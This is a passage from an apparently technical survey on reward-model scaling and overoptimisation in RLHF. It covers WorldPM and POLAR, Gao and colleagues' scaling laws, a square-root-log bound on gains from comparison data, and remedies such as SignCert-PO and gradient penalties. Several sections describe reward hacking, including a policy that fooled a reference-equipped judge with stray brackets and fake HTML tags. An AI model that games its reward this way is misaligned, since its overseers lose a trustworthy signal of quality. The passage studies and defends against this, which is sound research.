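Best-of-N selection gave similar results. The team sampled 256 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and used versions of WorldPM from different points in training to choose the best. The chosen responses got shorter as training went on. On Arena-Hard, whose judge is instructed to value concise answers, the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM's choices improved until about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge simply picks the better output "from a human perspective",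 they peaked at 0.6 million.

Correcting for style made a large difference on two of the subjective tests, one labelled by users of the Chatbot Arena website and one by GPT-4. After the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model generally did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, an advantage that had not been visible in the raw results. More training data still brought no improvement, and the team calls this an open question.

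WorldPM's loss did not fall on the third subjective test, HelpSteer2, either. A bias towards long or heavily formatted answers can't be the reason there, because trained annotators labelled the data under strict guidelines and correcting for style hardly changed the results. Wang and colleagues suggest that WorldPM and the annotators may disagree about other qualities. This explanation is difficult to check without naming and measuring those qualities, since it could account for a poor result on any subjective test.

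Disagreement between annotators could explain a flat curve more simply. When 73% of people prefer one response, for example, the loss can fall only from 0.693 to about 0.58, and a model may reach that minimum early. But disagreement doesn't explain why some losses rose.

A loss can rise without any change in the ranking. Suppose a reward model agrees with 65% of the labels and separates every pair by 0.6 points, which gives a loss of 0.65. If further training stretches every gap to 2 points, the loss rises to 0.83, even though the order within each pair is unchanged. Such overconfidence may have contributed to the rising curves, but it can't fully explain them. The style analysis also rescaled WorldPM's scores to fit each test, which removes overconfidence, and still found no gain from more data.

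StackExchange voters are also a particular group, who mostly judge technical answers for correctness. Beyond a certain point, their votes may be a poor guide to what someone wants from a chatbot. If so, more votes of the same kind wouldn't help, and the name "world preference" is too broad.

### What the votes add after fine-tuning

The team then fine-tuned WorldPM on three datasets of human or AI preference labels, the use Askell and colleagues had intended for such models. They compared the result with fine-tuning Qwen2.5 directly. The table gives the average accuracy on eight objective tests, calculated from the team's figures for each test.

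| Fine-tuning data | 7B, without WorldPM | 7B, with WorldPM | 72B, without WorldPM | 72B, with WorldPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 67.3% | 69.9% | 69.7% | 74.9% |
| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | 68.1% | 70.1% | 72.2% | 75.5% |
| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | 72.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.0% |

The votes help most when other labels are scarce. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the gain shrinks from 5.2 points with 7,000 pairs to 0.8 points with 800,000. The percentages in the paper's abstract look larger because they are relative. On one coding test, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 69.3%, which the paper lists as a 14% gain.

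WorldPM's loss on the adversarial tests had fallen for every size of model, but results on these tests improved less than one might expect. With RLHFlow, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on one of the three and got slightly worse on the other two. WorldPM already scored around 90% on two of these tests before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning lowered its accuracy. Fine-tuning can therefore partly undo an ability gained through a steady fall in pre-training loss.

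A test compared three versions of the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM, trained on 5, 10 and 15 million pairs. Most of the benefit came from the first 5 million pairs, and after that only scores on the objective tests improved consistently.

The team also trained QwQ-32B as a policy with each of two 72-billion-parameter reward models. Both reward models had learned from the same in-house labels, but one started from WorldPM. The policy trained with the WorldPM-based model scored higher on all eight benchmarks, with gains ranging from 0.1 points on AlpacaEval to 7.9 on an in-house coding test. As with POLAR, pre-training the reward model led to a better policy.

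### What a falling loss can and can't predict

Both studies used the Bradley–Terry loss and a similar amount of text, but they measured different things.

| | POLAR | WorldPM |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of each pair | Response from the same policy as the reference | Answer with more votes |
| Model sizes | Five, from 50 million to 1 billion | Three, from 1.5 to 72 billion |
| Training data | Up to 54 billion tokens | About 30 billion tokens |
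| Loss measured on | The pre-training task | 12 tests from other sources |
| Result | Fitted laws for parameters and compute | Different trends for different kinds of test |

The results don't contradict each other. WorldPM's loss on its own training task also fell as the data grew. The problems appeared only on other tests, and Dou and colleagues fitted no scaling laws to such tests. Their measurements therefore support the conclusion that more compute "consistently yields better RM performance" only if "performance" means recognising policies.

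The evidence that loss predicts usefulness is much stronger for language models than for POLAR. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, models trained on repeated or paraphrased text all followed a single curve relating validation loss to results on other benchmarks, so a developer could predict those results from the loss. At 7 billion parameters, POLAR's entire pre-training stage barely changed preference accuracy, though it did improve the policy trained with POLAR. Policies trained with POLAR-7B were also better than those trained with POLAR-1.8B, but two models are too few to establish a curve.

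A useful experiment would be to save versions of POLAR at several points in pre-training, fine-tune each on the same 150,000 rankings, and plot accuracy and policy gains against the loss. WorldPM did something close to this with its three versions.

### Other evidence on scale

Other studies of reward models mostly report benchmark accuracy instead of fitting a scaling law to the loss. They agree that scale helps and that the gains shrink quickly.

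*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures for model size. Its four reward models based on Qwen3 averaged 70.9% over seven benchmarks at 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2% at 1.7 billion, 77.8% at 4 billion and 79.3% at 8 billion. The gain per doubling in size fell from about 2.9 points to 1.5. In *SoliReward* (2025), which trains reward models for generated video, increasing the model to 8 billion parameters improved accuracy on unfamiliar data by as much as 5 points, but increasing it to 14 billion added little. *SoliReward* suggests that the larger model may have needed more data. Larger judges also helped in all three of RAL's tasks with checkable answers.

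Better data can make up for a large difference in size. The smallest Skywork-V2 model nearly matched an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, which averaged 71.2%. Newer starting networks probably deserve part of the credit. Liu and colleagues attribute their results to careful selection as well as quantity, having discarded 14 million of the 40 million pairs they collected. (That collection is probably the source of the 40 million labels that Dou and colleagues credited to the older Skywork-Reward-8B.)

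In studies from 2026, reward models tended to improve with more data, but the source of the data also mattered. Peng and colleagues trained WildReward on users' reactions and found that accuracy generally rose with the number of examples. For the same number of examples, accuracy was higher when they came from ten times as many users. In Fan and colleagues' experiments with mismatched web continuations, benchmark scores rose steadily up to the limit of 11 million tokens. With the same number of tokens, one collection of mathematical web pages raised the overall score by 7.7 points and another by 5.3.

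Fan and colleagues also varied the batch size, and with it the number of wrong continuations. Doubling the batch from 16 to 32 passages raised the gain on mathematics questions from 10.7 to 16.1 points. The gain on safety fell from 8.3 to 5.4, and the gain outside mathematics and safety barely changed (7.7 to 7.4). As with WorldPM, more of the same training signal kept helping on tests close to the training data after it had stopped helping on others.

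Two other methods levelled off early. *CDRRM* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge responses with them. The judge stopped improving after about 3,000 examples, even when given 20,000. Twelve times as much data raised the rubric writer's average score only from 85.6 to 86.0. The team thinks a good rubric makes judging so simple that a few examples are enough. Li and colleagues trained reward models on altered image captions and found that benchmark accuracy plateaued under every training change they tried.

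Benchmark scores may plateau because the benchmark's labels are noisy or its questions too easy, and a falling loss may reflect skills that no user needs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) avoids both problems by fitting a scaling law to the gain in gold reward as the number of comparisons grows from 600 to 300,000.

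## How much true reward a policy gains as data and optimisation grow

A developer can't tell from a reward model's falling loss how much the policy will improve. Measuring the improvement directly would mean paying people to judge thousands of responses at every stage of training, so researchers use a gold reward model in place of human judges. In their experiments, training on more comparisons raises the peak that true reward reaches before over-optimisation sets in, but only slowly.

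### A stand-in for people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) established the method. Its gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. A policy wrote pairs of responses, and the response that the gold model scored higher counted as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels and kept 10,000 for testing. They then optimised policies against the proxies, using best-of-N or PPO, and measured the results with the gold model.

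One prompt in these experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Of 100 answers, the proxy scored one about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model gave it −0.34. Of 30,000, the proxy scored one about a pothole highest, at 0.95, and the gold model gave it 0.55. The gold model therefore rated the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do. The experiments measure only how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so they don't show how far the gold model departs from people's judgments.

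### The shape of over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two formulas fitted the curves, where the starting policy's reward is 0:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the force that eventually reverses it. Each method has its own pair of constants.

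For best-of-N, the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about $\log N - 1$ when N is large. The square root makes sense because the best of N draws from a standard normal distribution averages close to $\sqrt{2\log N}$ for large N, a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses. The best of 10 draws averages 1.54 and the best of 1,000 averages 3.24, so a hundred times as many samples only about doubles the gain, even with a perfect reward model.

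If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2.5$, with a gain of 1.25, after about 1,400 samples. The gain returns to zero at $d=5$, where the divergence is four times as large, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion samples, so best-of-N rarely does catastrophic damage in practice. The RL curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak, and a training run can reach that point simply by continuing.

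The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the new results well when they extended the experiment to 60,000. The RL formula is obviously flawed because its slope is infinite at the start, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. For RL, $\alpha$ was nearly the same at every proxy size. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

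RL needed far more divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same gain, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation across the two methods. Compared at equal proxy scores, their curves looked more alike, and RL reached a higher peak.

The KL penalty made the policy stop moving away from the initial policy earlier, but it did not increase the gold reward at any given KL divergence, so stopping training early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

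### Why true reward falls

The simplest explanation of over-optimisation is noise in the proxy score. If that score is the gold reward plus an independent error, selecting high scores also favours positive errors. When the gold reward and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold reward rises on average half as much as the proxy score, so such noise can't explain a fall in the gold reward.

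Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. On this view, $\beta$ measures how badly the proxy fails on responses unlike its training data, and larger proxies fail less.

Overoptimisation can happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation.

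*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three alternatives to a rise followed by a fall for methods like best-of-N: true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall first and then recover. A developer therefore can't assume that an early gain or loss will last.

### What Gao and colleagues could not say about data

More comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ didn't follow a clean pattern as the data grew. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, against 0.693 for guessing. Repeating the same data for four passes barely lowered the loss, to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

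The team also suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally hard to exploit, regardless of their size or amount of training data, but found only weak evidence for this. If it were true in general, a developer could predict the policy's gain from the loss, which would make loss laws like POLAR's much more useful.

### The square-root-log law

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed a law for data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026. With $M$ comparisons and a policy that may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point, the achievable gain grows roughly as

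$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

The smaller quantity limits the gain in true reward. Further optimisation therefore helps only if there is enough data to support it, and more data helps only if the policy can move far enough to use it. In practice, $K$ should grow in proportion to $\log M$.

The law comes from a simplified model with these assumptions:

- Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
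- A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability $p$, independently of the others and of the rewards.
- The experimenter chooses the $M$ pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the future prompt.
- The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so its responses average $\mu$.

The trained policy sees the labels and the prompt and can use them in any way. Its gain $\Delta$, the average reward above $\mu$, then satisfies

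$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof derives the limit from $K$ and the limit from $M$ separately.

### The limit from divergence

Let $X$ be the reward of the chosen response minus $\mu$. Under the starting policy, $X$ is normal with mean zero, so for any positive number $t$ the average of $e^{tX}$ is $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. (A prompt with no suitable answer only lowers this average.)

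The next step uses a fact from the derivation of the best policy under a KL penalty. With $\beta=1$, the average reward minus the KL divergence can never exceed $\log Z$, where $Z$ is the starting policy's average of $e$ raised to the reward. Using $tX$ as the reward gives

$$t\Delta - K \le \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every $t$, so we can pick the value that gives the tightest bound, $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$. The two terms are then equal and add up to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

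The trained policy's choice depends on the rewards through the labels, so the inequality has to compare joint distributions of rewards, labels, prompts and choices. These distributions differ only in how the policy makes its choice, so the divergence between them is the average divergence between the policies.

A divergence of 2 thus allows a gain of at most $2\sigma$, and a divergence of 8 allows at most $4\sigma$. These limits hold even if the policy is optimised using the exact gold rewards.

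### The limit from data

$M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The labels carry no information about responses outside the data, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of $Z_{\max}$, which is the highest value of $R_i-\mu$ among suitable responses in the data, or zero if none of them is above $\mu$.

A maximum is hard to average directly, but $e^{tZ_{\max}}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over those responses. On average there are at most $2pM$ of them, and each contributes $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. The average of $e^{tZ_{\max}}$ is therefore at most $(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Because the exponential curves upwards, $e$ raised to the average of $tZ_{\max}$ can't exceed the average of $e^{tZ_{\max}}$. Taking logarithms gives

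$$\Delta \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This is the earlier inequality with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, so the best choice of $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

The argument does not depend on the labels' values, so it holds whether annotators give noisy labels or the exact reward of every response they see.

### How tight the limits are

To show that a method can come near the upper limit, Aouad and colleagues construct a case in which the experimenter compares every pair within a group of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses. With $M = 300{,}000$ comparisons, this ranks about 775 responses completely. The logarithm of $\sqrt{2M}$ is half that of $2M$, so when $p$ is fixed and the budget is large, the gain is at least about 71% of the upper limit. With noisy labels, ranking responses by their share of wins works almost as well once there are enough comparisons.

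The proxy in this construction scores each response by its expected gold reward given the labels. Any policy's average proxy score therefore equals its expected gold reward, so optimising the proxy harder can't lower the expected gold reward. The theory implies that gold reward plateaus. It doesn't explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed, which requires a proxy that overrates some responses.

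The assumption of independent rewards is the most restrictive, because real reward models learn qualities such as correctness from some responses and recognise them in others. If the gold reward were the length of the response, a few comparisons would reveal it for every response, and the limit from data would be far too low. The model allows for generalisation only through $p$, since one response can suit several prompts.

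### Testing the law

The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter policy generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which the team paired into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The policy then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The team tried different values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy.

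They fitted the peaks with $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$, and the $R^2$ was between 0.970 and 0.992 without label noise. When they drew the labels at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of them, the $R^2$ was between 0.947 and 0.963. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse, with $R^2$ values of 0.571 and 0.803 respectively for the smallest proxy without noise.

Plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well as the square root. For the smallest proxy with best-of-N, it reached 0.990 without noise, against 0.992 for the square root, and 0.954 with noise, against 0.951. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the larger proxies with clean labels, but did not distinguish between the two formulas for the smallest.

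Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ grows only from 6.4 to 12.6. Over that range, $\sqrt{\log M}$ deviates from a straight line in $\log M$ by at most about 4% of its total rise, so the two are hard to tell apart. The difference matters more for extrapolation. With a thousand times more data, the square root predicts a further gain 85% as large as the gain across the whole experiment, while plain $\log M$ predicts 111%.

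Increasing the number of comparisons a hundredfold, from 3,000 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 2.83 to 3.55, so the predicted gain grows by about a quarter. This ignores the fitted intercept $a$. A negative intercept would make the growth larger, as would a small $p$. If only 1% of responses suit a given prompt, the formula for the upper limit rises by 45% over the same range.

The team increased $M$ by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered all 1,000. Some of the benefit of a larger $M$ could therefore come from the variety of prompts. The results don't show how much 300,000 comparisons from a handful of prompts would help.

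The experiment also tested the minimum in the formula less well than the dependence on data. Best-of-8,192 has a divergence of 8.0, and $\log M$ passes that at about 3,000 comparisons. The peaks continued to rise beyond that point, although the formula, taken literally, predicts no further gain from data. This doesn't contradict the theory, which gives the growth only up to constant factors and leaves $p$ unknown, but it means that a developer can't simply set $K$ equal to $\log M$.

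### What remains untested

The team used no human labels and trained no policy. Besides best-of-N, they tried reweighting the 8,192 responses by the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which gave similar results. However, a real training run can produce responses that the starting policy would almost never write. They also used the gold model to find the best N, which developers can't do when true quality is unknown. The gold rewards weren't normally distributed, and on all four prompts the team examined in detail, they had a longer tail on the low side. The law still fitted, which suggests that it doesn't depend much on the exact shape of the distribution.

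Researchers haven't tested the law on discriminators that score a response against a reference, and the limit from data doesn't apply to them as it stands. That limit assumes that all information about rewards was collected before the prompt was known. A reference written for the prompt breaks this assumption because it can contain the right answer to a question that appears nowhere in POLAR's 150,000 rankings. The limit from divergence still applies because it doesn't depend on how the policy gets its information. A gold-reward experiment with POLAR would show whether references raise the peak in true reward, delay the fall that follows, or both.

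### Collecting new labels

The most direct remedy is to label the policy's new responses and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to estimate the benefit of splitting one run into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model. If the constants stay the same and the rounds' distances sum to $d$, the final gold reward rises by $\beta d\log k$, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty.

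*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested repeated rounds of RLHF in the AlpacaFarm simulation and also found diminishing gains. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round. Restarting from the original policy each round was reliable but limited how much the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Co-trained discriminators go further by updating the reward throughout the run, without new human labels.

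### Trusting uncertain scores less

Another approach, called pessimism, lowers the reward when the reward model is unsure. Developers often train several reward models and penalise disagreement among them. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues instead for a single model that predicts a distribution of rewards, and uses a formula to calculate the adjusted reward from that distribution. *From Curiosity to Caution* proves that the right kind of pessimism strictly improves on plain best-of-N in a simplified setting with normally distributed responses and linear rewards.

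*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives responses less weight in GRPO when their reward scores are uncertain. In its example, a prompt asks for a brief tip. A long, repetitive answer scores 20 and a good short one scores 8. The group's average is 9, so GRPO pushes the policy towards the long answer and slightly away from the good one. The paper's reward model predicts a range for each score, and the wider the range, the less weight the response gets. The weight is one half when the variance due to uncertainty equals the variance due to real differences in quality.

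Pan and colleagues say in their abstract that their method reduces reward hacking, but they leave policy training to future work, so they haven't yet tested this. The method's predictions were somewhat more accurate than those of the best alternative on the half of the responses with the least uncertainty, with an $R^2$ of 0.543 against 0.527 on one dataset and 0.794 against 0.770 on another.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did train policies. They start from the observation that the worst errors are errors of sign, where training makes a bad response more likely instead of less. For each response, their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how far the weights in the reward model's final layer would have to move before the response crossed from above the group's average to below it, or the reverse. With $A_j$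 for the response's score minus the average, and $h_j-\bar h$ for the same difference in the network's internal features, this distance is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}.$$

A response that differs greatly from the others in its features but only slightly in its score has a small $\Delta_j$. The method multiplies that response's effect on the policy by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ sets how cautious the method is. The calculation needs no extra reward models and adds almost no training time.

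The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's response to a human-written one on TL;DR, where the task is to summarise Reddit posts, and on AlpacaFarm's general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano was the gold model for the policies with 2.8 and 3 billion parameters.

| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary GRPO variant | Three reward models | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
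| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

On AlpacaFarm, ordinary training made both policies worse, while SignCert-PO improved them. SignCert-PO did not help the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on TL;DR, where a method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3%. The benefit was largest when the reward model had learned from the fewest comparisons. SignCert-PO still needs the KL penalty, because the gold reward collapsed when the penalty was very small.

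### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) argues that exploitable errors in a reward model tend to be sharp peaks, where a small change, such as odd formatting, raises the score a lot. True quality usually changes more gradually. The paper's method penalises the size of the training gradient, which steers the policy towards regions where the reward is flat. The proof assumes continuous actions, so it doesn't strictly cover text. The method could also still lead the policy to a flat region where the reward is wrong.

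One indirect way to penalise the gradient is to periodically reset the KL penalty's reference policy to the current policy. On TL;DR, this raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, which weakening the ordinary KL penalty couldn't match. Resetting made no real difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy (82.5% and 82.0%). On AlpacaFarm, a 3-billion-parameter policy reached a win rate of 59.2% with a direct gradient penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither.

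Such comparisons depend heavily on the settings, as the results for ordinary training show. The same Pythia model, on the same task and with the same gold model, reached 62.2% in this study but 21.0% in Ono and colleagues', although the two teams share several members. SignCert-PO's 60.0% is lower than the result for ordinary training in this study. A remedy's advantage over a baseline in one paper is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with a remedy from another.

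The team's most relevant experiment for reference-based rewards used a language model as judge. The judge saw the correct answer to each mathematics problem and rated the policy's response from 1 to 5. Without any penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It instead rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with the gradient penalty. In the same experiment, a smaller policy fooled the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, so giving a judge the correct answer evidently doesn't stop a policy from exploiting it.

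### Training the reward model against manipulation

Developers can also make the reward model itself harder to exploit. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, altered responses in ways that shouldn't improve them, such as inserting an unrelated sentence, and penalised the reward model whenever the altered version scored higher. They combined several types of alteration because resistance to one often didn't carry over to another.

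They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with the hardened reward model and another with an ordinary one. A language-model judge preferred the first policy's responses in 46.3% of comparisons and the second's in 42.6%, with the rest tied. With a stronger KL penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. These differences are small but statistically significant. The policies trained with hardened reward models also tended to stay closer to their starting point. In the 3-billion-parameter version, hardening had lowered the reward model's average preference accuracy from 63.3% to 62.9%.

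## Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

In POLAR's experiments, the more accurate of two reward models sometimes trained the worse policy. Researchers had reported the same result for ordinary reward models in 2024. The most developed explanation, from 2025, is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are.

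### The puzzle in 2024

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on copies of one dataset, with a different share of the labels reversed in each copy. They used each reward model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies. They then trained a policy with each proxy and calculated its gain as a share of the gain from training on the gold model. For best-of-N, this share had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the proxy's accuracy. For PPO the correlation was 0.61, and proxies of similar accuracy led to quite different results.

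In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported the stronger result that reward models of middling accuracy produced the best policies. They trained small T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions, using reward models saved at different points in their own training. The result held for relevance, factuality and completeness. They attribute it to overfitting to the most accurate reward models. Chance may also have contributed, because they picked the best of many runs, and a range of accuracies has more middling values than top ones. They also found that the rewards from the model that produced the best policy varied more than those from the most accurate model on relevance and completeness, but less on factuality.

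### Order and spread

Razin and colleagues turned this kind of variation into a theory. For a prompt $x$, they define the reward variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

The right-hand side is half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy. Accuracy measures only how many gaps have the right sign, whereas variance measures their size regardless of sign. Variance also depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because a response that the policy almost never gives contributes almost nothing.

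The link to learning is easiest to derive for a policy with one adjustable number $\theta_y$ per response, where $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. Let $V$ be the policy's average reward. Raising $\theta_y$ slightly changes $V$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big).$$

No probability exceeds 1, so $\pi(y)^2\le\pi(y)$, and the squared length of the gradient is

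$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\big(r(y)-V\big)^2\;\le\;\sum_y \pi(y)\big(r(y)-V\big)^2=\mathrm{Var}[r].$$

The gradient can't be longer than the standard deviation of the scores. If the policy's likely responses all score about the same, the objective is nearly flat in every direction, including toward a much better response.

If the policy follows this gradient without a KL penalty, its average gold reward $V_G$ rises at the rate

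$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r(y)-V\big)\big(r_G(y)-V_G\big).$$

A response helps training when its reward model score and its gold reward are both above average or both below. Its contribution depends on the product of their differences from their respective averages. The reward model's accuracy affects the sign of this product, and the spread of its scores affects the size.

### Two reward models, three responses

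Suppose a policy gives responses A, B and C equally often, and their gold rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0, for an average of 0.6. One reward model ranks all three correctly but scores them almost equally. Another ranks B above A but separates the scores widely. The table shows one gradient step of size 1 with each reward model.

| | Accurate but flat | One pair reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of A, B and C | 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.90, 0.00 |
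| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.00007 | 0.14 |
| Changes in $\theta$ | +0.003, 0, −0.003 | +0.033, +0.133, −0.167 |
| New probabilities | 33.4%, 33.3%, 33.2% | 34.2%, 37.8%, 28.0% |
| New gold reward | 0.601 | 0.644 |

The less accurate model raises the gold reward about 40 times as much in this step, mostly by moving the policy away from C. With long training and no KL penalty, however, its mistake leads to a policy that always gives B, for a gold reward of 0.8, while the accurate model would eventually lead to A and a gold reward of 1.

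With a KL penalty, a policy trained on the flat model may never get that far. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula for the best policy gives a gold reward of 0.63 with the flat model and 0.81 with the other, however long training lasts.

Multiplying the flat model's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example, where the gradient is exact. Real training estimates the gradient from a few samples, and Razin and colleagues warn that larger rewards also amplify the noise in that estimate. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the results.

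### The theorems

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective shrink too, which prevents this. Their first theorem covers any policy that generates text token by token with the usual softmax probabilities. The time $t_\gamma$ needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by $\gamma$ satisfies

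$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; c\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and the average is over the training prompts. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the learned one. A thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times as long.

The constant $c$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The square of the maximum length appears in the denominator, and for responses of up to 512 tokens $c$ includes a division by about 2 million. The theorem therefore describes a tendency and can't predict how long a real training run will take. It also gives only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

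The second theorem uses the simpler policy with one number per response. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to raise the gold reward by $\gamma$. Another reward model orders at most a fraction $2/|\mathcal{Y}|$ of pairs correctly, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses, yet training with it achieves the same increase in a time of order $1/\pi_0(y^\gamma)$. Here $y^\gamma$ is a response good enough to meet the goal. The accurate model gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate one gives $y^\gamma$ a far higher score than all other responses and ranks the rest backwards. Similar pairs of reward models exist at almost any two levels of accuracy, so the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful.

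The third theorem shows that no single ranking of reward models is right for every policy. Suppose two responses are both excellent, but one reward model gives a high score only to the first and another only to the second. A policy that already gives the first response fairly often learns quickly from the first reward model and extremely slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that favours the second response.

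None of this affects best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model therefore always picks the best of the N responses. This fits the stronger correlation that Wen and colleagues found for best-of-N.

### Testing the theory

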